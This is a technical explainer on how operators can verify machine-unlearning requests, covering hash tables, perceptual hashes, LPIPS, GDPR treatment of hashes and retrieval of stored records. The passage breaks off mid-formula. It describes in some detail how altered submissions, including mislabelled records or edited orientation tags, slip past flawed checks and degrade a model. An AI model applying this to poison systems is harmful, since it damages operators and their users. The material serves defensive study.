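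The survey can't show how common altered submissions would be in machine unlearning, because most of the organisations that answered would have been deleting ordinary records. There is no reason to use an uploaded copy in a calculation when deleting such records. More than half of the answers came from the public sector, followed by health, education, finance and retail. Only one of the 60 organisations that answered the German authorities worked mainly in IT.

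The Bulgarian authority highlighted one automated process as good practice. When someone requests erasure on certain digital platforms, the system immediately deletes the profile and its data and generates a record as proof. This is safe for a database because the system deletes the data it has stored. But if an equally automatic unlearning service computed its update from uploaded files, it would use an altered picture without checking it.

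### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI explains its procedure in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. People can use it with or without a ChatGPT account. The requester provides:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses, such as a name or phone number
- links to chats in which they appear
- detailed reasons for removing them
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued document
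- a contact email address

OpenAI also suggests including any web addresses that appear in those chats. Someone acting for another person may have to document their authority. OpenAI does not ask for a copy of any training data. It uses the chat links and web addresses to help find the information, and it promises to stop that information from appearing in responses. This procedure does not require OpenAI to compute a change to the model from a file that the requester chose.

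OpenAI treats the requester's identity and the accuracy of the request as separate matters. It requires proof of identity, but it relies on the evidence the person submits to judge accuracy and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

Requiring proof of identity from everyone seems to conflict with the EDPB's warning about indiscriminate demands, although that warning concerned access requests. OpenAI may have more reason than many organisations to doubt a requester's identity. A requester without an account has no login to check, and a false request could suppress accurate information about somebody else.

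OpenAI uses a different check for deleting an account. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, people deleting their own account through its privacy portal must verify the account's email address or a phone number already linked to it. Those with access to neither can't complete the process. The copy of OpenAI's privacy policy on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, adds that OpenAI may ask for more personal data if it suspects fraud, and won't honour a request if it can't verify who made it.

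These checks suit requests in which the person only points to information or an account. If a developer added an upload field to such a form and used the files for unlearning, it would need to check the files separately, however thoroughly it verified the people who sent them.

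## What does an exact hash comparison catch, and what does it wrongly reject?

The strictest check on an uploaded file compares its cryptographic hash with hashes that the developer computed before training. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely when any bit of the file changes. The check therefore rejects every altered copy, however similar it looks, but it also wrongly rejects copies that an honest user has only re-saved.

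### How a cryptographic hash works

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The computer pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 64 bytes. It starts with a fixed string of 256 bits and mixes in each block in turn, using 64 rounds of simple arithmetic per block. The final 256 bits are the hash. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result.

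In the usual computer encoding, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3, so comparing the hashes doesn't reveal that the words are nearly the same.

*Introducción al hash*, a 2019 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection authority, reprints a definition from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under this definition, it must be practically impossible to recover a file from its hash, to find another file with the same hash as a given file, or to find any two files that share a hash.

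Finding any two files that share a hash is the easiest of these for an attacker, because they can choose both files. Someone who contributes training data could prepare such a pair before training, contribute one file and submit the other for unlearning years later. ENISA advises against the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 because of known weaknesses of this kind, and recommends SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or SHA-3.

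There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, so the chance that an altered picture accidentally matches one of 50,000 stored hashes is about 4 in 10⁷³, which is negligible.

### The hash table check

Before training, the developer computes the hash h(z) of every record z in the training set D and stores the results in a table:

T = {h(z) : z in D}

When a request arrives, the operator computes the hash of each submitted record s and accepts the record only if h(s) is in T.

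Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe such a table in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*. In their scenario, a developer trains the model and hands it to a service provider, which has asked for a hash table of the training data. The provider can then reject uploads that don't match. Because the provider needs only the hashes, this answers Hu and colleagues' argument that a host should not store users' data. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a table of SHA-256 hashes takes 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 154 megabytes for the pixel values.

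According to Ma and colleagues, the table defeats earlier attacks that rely on perturbed copies, including the one by Hu and colleagues. (The attack by Ma and colleagues gets past the table with data that match exactly.) That claim is true if the hash is cryptographic. However, for hash verification they cite "Robust image hashing", a 2000 paper about fingerprints that tolerate small changes to a picture. A perturbed copy might pass a check that uses such fingerprints.

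An altered copy can pass a cryptographic hash check only if the hash function is broken or the operator has built the check wrongly. This includes Huang and colleagues' altered pictures. They found that checks on submissions mostly fail, but all six checks they tried measure how close a submission is to a stored record, and none requires an exact match.

### Ways to build the check wrongly

One mistake is to let the requester supply the reference hash. Suppose an upload form asks for a picture and its hash. The requester could alter a portrait, compute the hash of the altered version and send both. The operator would compute the same hash from the file, but the match would show only that the file arrived undamaged.

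The same thing can go wrong before training. If contributors send hashes with their data and the developer copies those hashes into the table, someone can contribute a genuine portrait with the hash of an altered one. The developer then trains on the genuine portrait, but the altered one later passes the comparison. To prevent this, the developer has to compute every hash from the data it trains on.

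The check also fails if the hash covers the input but not the label, because unlearning uses both. In the earlier example with two parameters, the training record was x = (1, 0) with the label 0.8, and the correct step moved θ from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1). If a requester submits the same x with the label 0, the hash still matches. But the difference between prediction and label is now 1 instead of 0.2, so the step moves θ to (1.5, 1), five times as far as it should. Such a check would still catch the attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, which alter the pixels, but an attacker could easily design a new attack that changes the label instead.

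One remedy is to hash the input and label together, but simply joining them can be ambiguous. The text "room 1" with the label 12 and the text "room 11" with the label 2 both become "room 112", so they have the same hash. Including the length of each part in the hashed data removes the ambiguity. Alternatively, the operator can store the original label next to the hash and ignore the one the requester sends.

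A subtler mistake is to hash data that differ from what the program unlearns. Many cameras store a photograph in the sensor's orientation and add a tag specifying how to rotate it for display. If the operator hashes only the stored pixel values but the unlearning program rotates the photograph according to the tag, a requester can edit the tag to change the image that is unlearned without changing the hash.

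The two-by-two portrait from the earlier example has the values 0.50 and 0.25 in its top row and 0.75 and 0.10 in its bottom row. Turned clockwise, it has 0.75 and 0.50 at the top and 0.10 and 0.25 at the bottom. With the same parameters as before, the prediction is

0.75 − 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.10

instead of 0.90. The label is 1, so the difference between prediction and label grows from −0.10 to −0.90, and the gradient ascent step becomes nine times as long.

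The same gap exists if the operator hashes a picture at a web address and later downloads it again for unlearning, since the owner of the page can replace the picture in between. It also affects the face recognition service that Shrishak mentions, in which the requester's device sends numerical features instead of photographs. A matching hash of the photograph would not show that the features came from it. The operator would have to hash the features, and an honest requester might fail that check because different processors can round the same calculation differently.

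The safe rule is to hash the exact numbers and labels that the program will use to compute the unlearning step, and to compute the step from that same copy.

### Honest copies that fail

Many people who want their data removed no longer have the exact file. Huang and colleagues designed their checks to tolerate differences because an honest user might have a re-encoded version of the training image.

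Saving a copy of a photograph as a JPEG, the most common format for photographs, can easily change it. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by numbers for its average brightness and for coarser and finer patterns. It then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. With a step size of 10, a value of 14.6 becomes 1, which the decoder turns back into 10. At the highest quality setting the step size is 1, but 14.6 still becomes 15.

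Huang and colleagues note that JPEG can lose data even at a quality setting of 100. Settings of 70 to 80 are common, and the command-line tool of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used JPEG program, uses 75 by default.

The table shows how typical changes affect two kinds of exact check, one on the whole file and one on the decoded pixel values.

| Change to the copy | Hash of the file | Hash of the pixel values |
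|---|---|---|
| New file name | matches | matches |
| Edited date or camera details | fails | matches |
| Re-saved in a lossless format | usually fails | matches |
| Re-saved as a JPEG | fails | almost always fails |
| Resized or cropped | fails | fails |
| Altered to damage the model | fails | fails |

An exact hash comparison rejects both a photograph that a messaging app has compressed and one that someone has altered to damage the model. A failed match doesn't show how much the files differ or why.

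Sometimes the requester has the original and the developer has a changed copy. If a website shrank a photograph before the developer scraped it, the photographer's file won't match the training record. There seem to be no published figures on how often honest requests would fail this way. The rate probably depends on how the developer collected the data. Contributors who uploaded files directly and kept them would usually pass, but people whose pictures the developer scraped often would not.

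The duty to erase still applies after a failed match, but a host that has only the hash table cannot find the record any other way. It would have to pass the request to the developer.

### Conversion to a standard form

An operator can avoid some false rejections by converting every record to a standard form before hashing it. For a picture, the conversion c might decode the file, rotate the picture upright and keep only the pixel values. The table then contains h(c(z)) for every training record z, and the operator accepts a submission s if h(c(s)) is in the table.

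This removes harmless differences between files, such as an edited date or a different lossless format. It is also safe, provided the developer trains on c(z) and the operator unlearns c(s). A match means that c(s) and c(z) are identical, so the unlearning step uses exactly the numbers the model learned from. If the operator checks c(s) but unlearns s, any difference that the conversion removes can still reach the model, as the turned portrait did.

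Converting a file to a standard form can't restore what compression has discarded. With a step size of 1, JPEG stores both 14.6 and 15.3 as 15, and no program can tell from the 15 which value the original had. The conversion could make the compressed copy match both originals only if it gave them the same standard form, and then the check couldn't tell the two originals apart.

The operator can't reliably make the copies match by re-saving everything at one low quality setting, because rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. For example, re-saving with a step size of 10 rounds a training value of 14.6 to 10. If the requester's copy was already saved as a JPEG with a step size of 4, its value is 16, which the operator's conversion rounds to 20.

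Coarser rounding of the pixel values makes such mismatches rarer, but the hashes match only if every value agrees, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values. If re-saving gives each one an independent 1 per cent chance of landing on a different rounded value, a copy passes about once in 25 trillion attempts. Rounding coarsely enough to avoid this would remove much of the picture's detail. The developer would then have to train on the less detailed pictures too, or accept that the unlearning step no longer uses the training values.

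A perceptual hash stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks the same, so a check that uses one accepts many re-saved copies. However, the check no longer guarantees that an accepted copy is identical to the training record.

### Are stored hashes personal data?

European regulators generally treat a hash of personal data as personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, adopted in final form on 7 July 2026, apply this even to hashes protected by a salt (a random value that the operator adds to the data before hashing) or by a secret key used in the calculation. The guidelines concern blockchains, but their reasoning should also apply to a hash table for unlearning, because it contains the same kind of data.

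The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, similarly warned companies in a 2024 article not to claim that hashing makes data anonymous. The same input always gives the same hash, so companies can use the hash to track a person over time. If there are few possible inputs, someone can also hash all of them and look for a match, which takes seconds for US Social Security numbers. The FTC accepts that secure hash functions have valid security uses, which presumably include checking submissions.

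Anyone who obtained an unprotected hash table and already had a photograph could find out whether it was in the training set. If the developer trained the model on pictures of patients with a certain disease, a match would reveal the patient's diagnosis. Short text records, such as a name with a phone number, are more exposed because an outsider can guess them, whereas nobody could find a photograph by trying every possible combination of pixels.

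A secret key greatly reduces these risks. According to the EDPB, only someone with both the original data and the key can in theory verify a properly keyed hash. The EDPB also says that hashes without a key or salt generally don't protect confidentiality well enough on a public blockchain. An unlearning table would not normally be public, but it could leak. The operator uses the same key for every record, so the key doesn't complicate the check. In Ma and colleagues' scenario, though, the developer would have to give the key to the service provider along with the table.

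The EDPS considers a separate random salt for every record even safer. The operator then can't look up the hash of a submission directly, because it first needs to know which salt to use. It can try every salt, which is quick for 50,000 records and slower for billions, or ask the requester for a record number. But the EDPS warns that storing identifiers next to a hash makes it easier to work out who the hash is about.

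Deleting the random values can make the hashes anonymous if the operator has designed the whole system carefully. However, the EDPS points out that the operator can then no longer validate the hashes. An operator therefore can't check submissions against a hash table that it has made anonymous to itself.

The table might still be anonymous to somebody else. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accepts that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. This follows a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about survey responses that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had shared with the consultancy Deloitte. The law firm William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains that Deloitte had only coded responses, without access to the key that linked them to people. The court held that coding can, depending on the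 circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.

By that logic, a storage company that holds a keyed table without the key might not be holding personal data, but a host that has the key and receives requests from named people could hardly argue the same. The position may still change, as the public consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, EU negotiations on amending the GDPR have also touched on the definition of personal data.

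If the hashes are personal data, the operator needs a legal basis for keeping them, a time limit on storage and suitable security. It should also delete a record's hash after unlearning the record. Otherwise it would keep data about someone who asked for erasure, and a second request for the same record would still match a hash in the table even though the record is no longer in the training set.

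## Why can altered data pass a check that tolerates small differences?

A tolerant check accepts any submission close enough to a stored record, so unlike an exact comparison, it can accept copies that honest users have re-saved. But the changes that damage a model can be smaller than those ordinary JPEG compression makes. In that case, a check lenient enough to accept the honest copies also accepts the harmful submissions.

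An operator that keeps the training pictures can measure a submitted picture's distance from them directly. One that doesn't keep them can store a perceptual hash of each picture instead.

### How perceptual hashes work

Huang and colleagues tested four hashes from ImageHash, a public software library. By default, each converts the picture to greyscale and produces 64 bits.

- The average hash shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 pixels and works out their average brightness. Pixels brighter than the average give a 1 and the rest give a 0.
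- The difference hash shrinks the picture to 9 by 8 pixels and compares each pixel with its neighbour in the same row. The bit is 1 if the brightness rises from left to right.
- The frequency hash, which Huang and colleagues call perceptual hashing, shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of wave patterns, much as JPEG does with its blocks. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records whether the value for each is above the median.
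- The wavelet hash repeatedly splits the picture into a half-size version and the detail lost by halving it. It stops when the small version has 8 by 8 values and records which of them are above the median.

The operator compares two pictures by counting the bits in which their hashes differ. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* that colour changes and noise barely affect hashes of this general type, but cropping changes them a lot because it shifts the squares into which the software divides the picture.

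### An average hash of four pixels

Suppose a picture has only four pixels, with brightness values of 10, 200, 60 and 180 on a scale from 0 to 255. The average is 112.5. The hash records 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, so it is 0, 1, 0, 1.

Suppose a requester changes every pixel by 20 and submits 30, 180, 80 and 160. The average is still 112.5 and the hash is still 0, 1, 0, 1.

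No other combination of changes of up to 20 would alter a bit either. The pixel closest to the average is the 60. Even if it rises to 80 and the others fall as far as they can, to 0, 180 and 160, the average is 105, which is still above 80. The next closest is the 180. Even if it falls to 160 and the others rise to 30, 220 and 80, the average is 122.5, which is still below 160.

The first pixel can take 31 whole-number values within these limits (it can't go below 0), and each of the others can take 41. About 2.1 million pictures therefore have the same hash as the original. Their hashes are at distance zero from the stored hash, so even the strictest threshold accepts them all.

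The two-by-two portrait from the earlier example has the same problem. The training record and the altered submission both have an average of 0.40 and the hash 1, 0, 1, 0. Yet the altered submission makes the gradient ascent step about 1.8 times as long as it should be.

### Pixel distance and LPIPS

The other two checks in the experiment don't reduce the picture to a few bits. Pixel distance compares a submission s with a stored picture z value by value:

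d(s, z) = √ Σ (sᵢ − zᵢ)²

In the four-pixel example, each value differs by 20, so the distance is √(4 × 400) = 40. The distance is zero only if the pictures are identical. It weights all pixels equally, so slightly brightening a whole photograph can produce a larger distance than drawing a mark on somebody's face.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is meant to be closer to human judgement. It runs both pictures through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal values at several layers. It weights the differences to fit people's answers about which of two pictures looks more like a third.

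To measure pixel distance, the operator needs the stored pictures. For LPIPS, the operator could keep the network's internal values instead, and Huang and colleagues include LPIPS among the options for operators that can't store all their training data.

### Setting the threshold

With a distance d and a threshold τ, the operator accepts a submission s if

d(s, z) ≤ τ for the nearest stored record z

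Raising τ makes the check reject fewer honest copies (false rejections) and accept more altered copies (false acceptances).

A threshold can work well against unrelated pictures. Singhi and colleagues estimate how often such pictures match by treating each bit of the hash as an independent coin toss. By the same calculation, if an operator allows up to 10 of 64 bits to differ, an unrelated picture matches a given record about once in 100 million attempts, and at least one of 50,000 records about once in 2,000. The true rate for simple hashes is probably higher, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so their bits aren't independent.

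An altered copy of a training picture is much harder to exclude because the attacker starts with the original, at distance zero, and chooses how far to move from it.

Researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to judge a check without choosing a threshold τ. For every τ, the curve plots the share of altered copies the check catches against the share of honest copies it wrongly rejects. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered copy is farther from its original than a randomly chosen honest copy, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means the check is no better than chance.

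Suppose three honest copies have distances of 2, 4 and 6 from their originals, and three altered copies have distances of 1, 1 and 3. Of the nine ways to pair an altered copy with an honest one, the altered copy is farther from its original in only one (3 against 2), so the AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11. To accept all the honest copies, the operator needs a threshold of at least 6, which also accepts all the altered ones. With a threshold of 2, the operator catches one altered copy and rejects two of the three honest ones.

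### The test of six checks

Huang and colleagues ran their test on 100 CIFAR images. To represent honest requests, they re-saved each image as a JPEG at quality settings of 20, 50 and 80, where a lower setting loses more detail.

In one version of the attack, the attacker could change the pixels by any amount, while in the other, each altered copy had to stay within a fixed pixel distance of the original. The limit weakened the attack only a little. Accuracy on the retained images fell by 84.1 percentage points with the limit and 92.8 without it.

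The table gives the AUROC of each check. The number in each column heading is the JPEG quality of the honest copies.

| Check | No limit, 20 | No limit, 50 | No limit, 80 | With limit, 20 | With limit, 50 | With limit, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Frequency hash | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Difference hash | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
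| Wavelet hash | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| LPIPS | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pixel distance | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the limit, all six checks worked fairly well. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 in most cases, and the values they print are all at least 0.80. The checks worked best when the honest copies were high quality, because those copies were closest to the originals.

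With the limit, every value was below 0.5, which means the altered copies were usually closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were. For LPIPS and pixel distance, the value of 0.00 means that nearly every altered copy was closer than every honest one, even at quality 80. An operator using either check would have to reject nearly all the JPEG copies before catching any altered ones. Huang and colleagues say in their abstract that most of the checks fail against such attacks, but by these figures all six do.

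The result for pixel distance follows almost directly from the attack's design. The attack limited pixel distance, and the limit was evidently smaller than the change JPEG compression makes at quality 80. The result for LPIPS is more informative because the attack didn't limit LPIPS.

LPIPS went from being the best check to being one of the two worst, which Huang and colleagues remark on but don't explain. A likely reason is that LPIPS and pixel distance respond to very small changes and so rank the copies by the size of the change. This puts altered copies at the far end of the ranking when the alterations are large and at the near end when they are small. A hash gives only a whole number of differing bits, so many altered and honest copies probably tied, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If so, the frequency hash's 0.43 reflects these ties and doesn't make it a better detector than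 LPIPS.

All six checks measure how much a picture has changed, but the damage also depends on the direction of the change, as in the linear model described earlier. JPEG's rounding errors aren't chosen to harm the model, so they can be larger than an attacker's changes and still do little harm. This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues don't report how accurate the model was after unlearning the JPEG copies.

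A threshold still restricts the attacker. In the linear model, halving the permitted change doubles the number of copies the attacker needs. But in the experiment, keeping the changes small enough to pass every check reduced the damage by less than a tenth.

### Would reversing the rule help?

If altered copies are closer to the originals than honest copies are, an operator might try rejecting submissions that are too close. Reversing the rule turns an AUROC of 0.00 into 1.00, so LPIPS and pixel distance would become perfect detectors on these data. The hashes would improve less; the wavelet hash at quality 80, for example, would reach only 0.63.

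The reversed rule would reject the exact original, whose distance is zero. The operator could avoid this by first accepting anything that passes an exact hash comparison. But the rule would still wrongly reject pictures that people had re-saved at very high quality, because those copies are also very close to the original.

The bigger problem is that attackers can choose how much to change the data. Reversing the rule would reduce the AUROC of LPIPS against the attack without a limit from 0.99–1.00 to 0.00–0.01. An attacker who knew that the operator rejected close copies could make larger changes.

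The operator could instead set a lower and an upper threshold and accept only submissions whose distance is typical of JPEG copies. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but their attack did severe damage with changes smaller than JPEG's and with changes that were mostly larger, so it would probably also work with changes of about the same size. The accepted range would also have to be wide, because a copy saved at quality 20 differs from the original much more than one saved at quality 80.

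### Limits of the experiment

Hashes may be even less sensitive to fine changes in images larger than CIFAR's, though the experiment didn't test this. The average hash shrinks every image to 8 by 8 pixels. Each of those pixels represents 16 original pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR image, but 784 in a 224-by-224 image, a common size for image classifiers. Fine changes are more likely to average out over that many pixels.

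JPEG compression was the only non-malicious change considered, but people also crop, resize and screenshot their pictures. At least with simple hashes, a check that accepted cropped copies would need a much higher threshold, which would let attackers alter the data more.

The attacker also did not try to fool any particular check, apart from staying within the pixel limit. Someone who knew which hash the operator used could look for changes that do the most damage without altering that hash. In these respects, the experiment probably makes tolerant checks look better than they are.

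However, the checks were old. The four hashes follow simple fixed rules, and LPIPS dates from 2018. Newer image-matching models recognise copies far more reliably, but there seem to be no published tests of them on altered unlearning submissions. The closest evidence comes from research on content moderation, where attackers usually want an altered copy to go unrecognised rather than to match the original.

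### Escaping a match and keeping one

Platforms use perceptual hashes to find copies of pictures they have banned. In an evasion attack, someone changes a banned picture until it no longer matches, so that they can upload it again. In a collision attack, someone changes an unrelated picture until it matches a banned one. An attacker who submits altered data for unlearning starts with a picture that matches and needs it to still match after the changes.

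| Attack | Starting picture | Result the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | a listed picture | it stops matching |
| Collision | an unrelated picture | it starts matching |
| Altered unlearning submission | a training picture | it still matches |

Much of the early work on evasion concerned client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone checks pictures against a list of hashes before an encrypted messaging app sends them. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye altered more than 99.9 per cent of images so that they escaped detection while still showing the same content. Their attack didn't require access to the hash's inner workings. They concluded that a threshold high enough to make the attack much harder would probably lead to over a billion wrongly flagged images a day.

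Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues studied NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple developed to detect images of child sexual abuse. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), they found that it was "in no way robust" against evasion, even by attackers who couldn't compute its gradients. They also produced collisions and suggested that a second hash on Apple's server, hidden from attackers, would make collisions less useful.

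These results don't by themselves show that tolerant checks fail in unlearning. If anything, a hash that changes easily would help the operator, because an altered submission might then fail to match. But evasion attacks work by finding the particular small changes that alter the hash, and an unlearning attacker has no reason to make those changes. The attacker can make other changes and, if they know the hash, confirm that the picture still matches before submitting it.

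The hidden second hash would probably help less in unlearning than against collisions. An attacker would find it difficult to make an unrelated picture match a hash they can't see, but a slightly altered training picture is likely to match the original under most perceptual hashes anyway, because they are designed to ignore slight changes.

### Newer image-matching models

Recent matching systems use large neural networks to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compare the lists. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) tested several of these networks on two kinds of pair: a photograph with a heavily edited version of itself, and two unrelated photographs. The best versions of two leading networks, DINOv2 and SSCD, distinguished the two kinds of pair with AUROCs of 0.990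 and 0.986.

Fairoze and colleagues, who had full access to the networks, then altered the pictures to make related pairs look different to the network and unrelated pairs look similar. Changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 reduced the AUROC of the best SSCD network to 0.057. DINOv2 resisted the attack noticeably better, and more accurate networks tended to be slightly more resistant, but the attack could break every network they tested.

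The 0.057 figure combines broken and forced matches, so it doesn't show how easy each was to achieve. Still, forcing two unrelated pictures to match should be harder than keeping an altered training picture matched to its original. There is little reason to think an operator could stop altered submissions just by replacing its hash with one of these networks.

Developers also train newer systems to ignore deliberate changes. Singhi and colleagues built DinoHash, a 96-bit hash based on DINOv2, to trace AI-generated pictures after people have cropped, compressed or filtered them. They trained it to produce a stable hash even when someone alters a picture specifically to change its hash. That stability is right for tracing pictures, but in unlearning it would let even more altered copies match their training records.

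Singhi and colleagues say this training makes both evasion and collisions extremely difficult. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) report otherwise for evasion in *Double Down on Defense*. They attacked eight image hashes with full access to each, and evasion succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded every time against DINOHash, which comes from some of the same researchers as Singhi's work. The two findings may differ because of the size of the changes Sun, Kim and colleagues allowed.

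Sun and colleagues then added a defence that reduced this rate to 11.8 per cent. The system adds random noise to both the submitted picture and the stored reference, compares them, and repeats this many times. It treats the pictures as a match if most of the comparisons match. The defence also slightly alters each reference picture before publication so that later copies match it more securely.

The random noise makes a mathematical guarantee possible. For a stored reference r and a matching picture q, Sun and colleagues compute a radius R such that, with high statistical confidence,

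q + e still matches r for every change e shorter than R

R averaged about 0.3. For content moderation, this guarantees that no change within the radius can hide a banned picture. If an unlearning operator used the same system, r would be the training record and q could be an identical copy. The formula would then guarantee that the check accepts every sufficiently small alteration of the record, including any that harm the model.

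In practice, data still matched after much larger changes. Sun and colleagues allowed changes with a length of 40 and tried to break the match, but succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average. An attacker who wanted to keep the match would have had an easier task.

Resistance to evasion is a poor measure of what an unlearning operator needs. With the defence, C-PDQ, one of the eight hashes, resisted every attempt to evade it. But in the configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without the defence, so it would offer no protection against altered submissions.

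The defence also made some hashes less tolerant of ordinary edits. For SSCD, the share of edited copies that no longer matched rose from 0.5 to 23.6 per cent, mainly because of cropping and rotation. An unlearning operator using the defence with SSCD would therefore turn away more honest requesters while still accepting small harmful changes.

Other copy detectors tolerate plainly visible changes. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes one for finding generated pictures that reproduce training images. In a test on a single pair of pictures, the detector still found a match when the researchers rotated the training image by 30 degrees, flipped it upside down or covered a tenth of it. The similarity score was 1.000 for the unchanged pair and at least 0.85 after each change. This tolerance helps identify which training image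 a picture came from, but an operator who computed the unlearning step from an upside-down copy would have most of the pixel values in the wrong place.

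## How can an operator make sure that only the original data are unlearned?

An operator can use the upload only to find the stored training record, and then unlearn that record. Huang and colleagues proposed this procedure after their six checks failed against subtle changes. It spares the operator from judging whether the upload is close enough to the original. An operator without stored originals needs the contributor to return the exact training data, along with evidence that they are the training data.

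### Unlearning the nearest stored record

Let s be the uploaded picture and d a distance between pictures. The operator looks for

z* = the record z in D for which d(s, z) is smallest

and unlearns z* with its stored label. For a single record, the gradient ascent step becomes

θ′ = θ + η · ∇ℓ(θ; z*)

The upload s doesn't appear in this step. It affects only which record the operator picks.

In the earlier example with two parameters, computing the step from an altered upload moved θ from (1, 1) to (1.25, 1.075). If the operator instead computes the step from the nearest stored record, (1, 0), θ moves to (1.1, 1), the correct result. Any other upload gives the same result as long as (1, 0) is its nearest stored record. This gives approximate unlearning the protection that full retraining and SISA already have.

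The search can use the same distances as a tolerant check, but small alterations no longer matter. The closer an altered copy is to its original, the more reliably the search finds the original. In Huang and colleagues' test, the subtly altered copies were usually closer to the originals than honest JPEG copies were, so a search that works for honest copies should also work for altered ones. Image-matching models that ignore cropping and rotation are also more useful for searching than for checking. If someone uploads their photograph upside down and the model still finds the right record, the operator unlearns the stored, upright version.

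For some distances, a simple condition guarantees the right match. Suppose the upload s is within a distance r of its original z, and every other record is more than 2r from z. Then for any other record z′,

d(s, z′) ≥ d(z, z′) − d(s, z) > 2r − r = r

so z is the nearest record. This works for pixel distance and for the number of differing bits in a hash. Real training sets often contain pictures that are closer together than that, however, and Huang and colleagues' discussion of the procedure gives no figures for how often the search would find the right one.

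### How the search can go wrong

An owner who edits a picture in good faith can move it closer to somebody else's record than to their own. The four-pixel picture from the earlier example has brightness values of 10, 200, 60 and 180, and another person's picture might have the values 40, 220, 100 and 200. If the owner of the first picture uploads a copy that an app has brightened by 40, its values are 50, 240, 100 and 220. Its pixel distance is 80 from the owner's own record and only 30 from the other person's, so the operator unlearns the wrong picture. The average hash wouldn't distinguish the pictures, because all three have the hash 0, 1, 0, 1.

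The search returns a nearest record even for a picture that the developer never used or a square of random pixels. The operator therefore still needs to reject uploads that are too far from their nearest record, but the threshold only has to exclude unrelated pictures. Excluding them gets harder as the training set grows. By the earlier estimate for a 64-bit hash with 10 bits of tolerance, an unrelated picture would match about ten of a billion records, so a large operator would need longer hashes or embeddings.

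Near-duplicates cause a different problem. A developer may have scraped the same portrait from five websites that each compressed it differently. If the operator unlearns only the nearest copy, the model keeps what it learned from the other four. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving that an operator has unlearned data, calls a record a "gradient replica" if it changes the model in almost the same way as the deleted one, even if the two look different. In the two-parameter example, the record (2, 0) with the label 1.9 has the same gradient, (0.2, 0), as the record (1, 0) with the label 0.8.

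The operator could unlearn every record within a certain distance of the upload, or every record with a similar gradient, but some of those records may belong to other people. Wang and colleagues warn that this approach could cause disputes with those owners, require extra computation, and let malicious requesters get legitimate data removed. They leave the problem open.

A malicious requester could also upload somebody else's photograph, perhaps from a public profile, to have it removed. An identity check is useful here. If the developer recorded who contributed each picture, the operator can search only the requester's own contributions, so a wrong match doesn't affect anyone else's data. Scraped pictures usually have no such record. The operator could show the requester the picture it found and ask for confirmation, but if the match is wrong, this would disclose another person's photograph.

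Retrieval also doesn't stop an attacker from choosing genuine records whose removal does unusual harm, as Huang and colleagues point out.

### Requests by record number

If the requester supplies a record's index, the operator doesn't need to search for a match. Ma and colleagues note that attacks with perturbed copies fail when the requester provides only an index, since there is no uploaded data to perturb.

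A record number distinguishes between near-duplicates that a search might confuse. But one wrong digit can point to an unrelated picture, so the operator has to confirm that the record belongs to the requester. The operator could also ask for a rough copy and check that it resembles the record. A tolerant check is safe here because the operator doesn't compute anything from the copy.

Contributors need to receive and keep the numbers that identify their records, which is realistic in a medical study but not when a developer has scraped people's photographs. Each number also identifies only one record. In the protocol from *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the server attaches an identifier to each data point, so if two people contribute the same picture, deleting one person's record leaves the other's in the training set.

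### Signed receipts

An operator that keeps no originals can have the contributors store them. To support this, the developer gives each contributor a receipt digitally signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one.

When someone contributes a photograph, the developer converts it to the exact values it will train on and returns them to the contributor. It also computes

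t = h(record number, pixel values, label)

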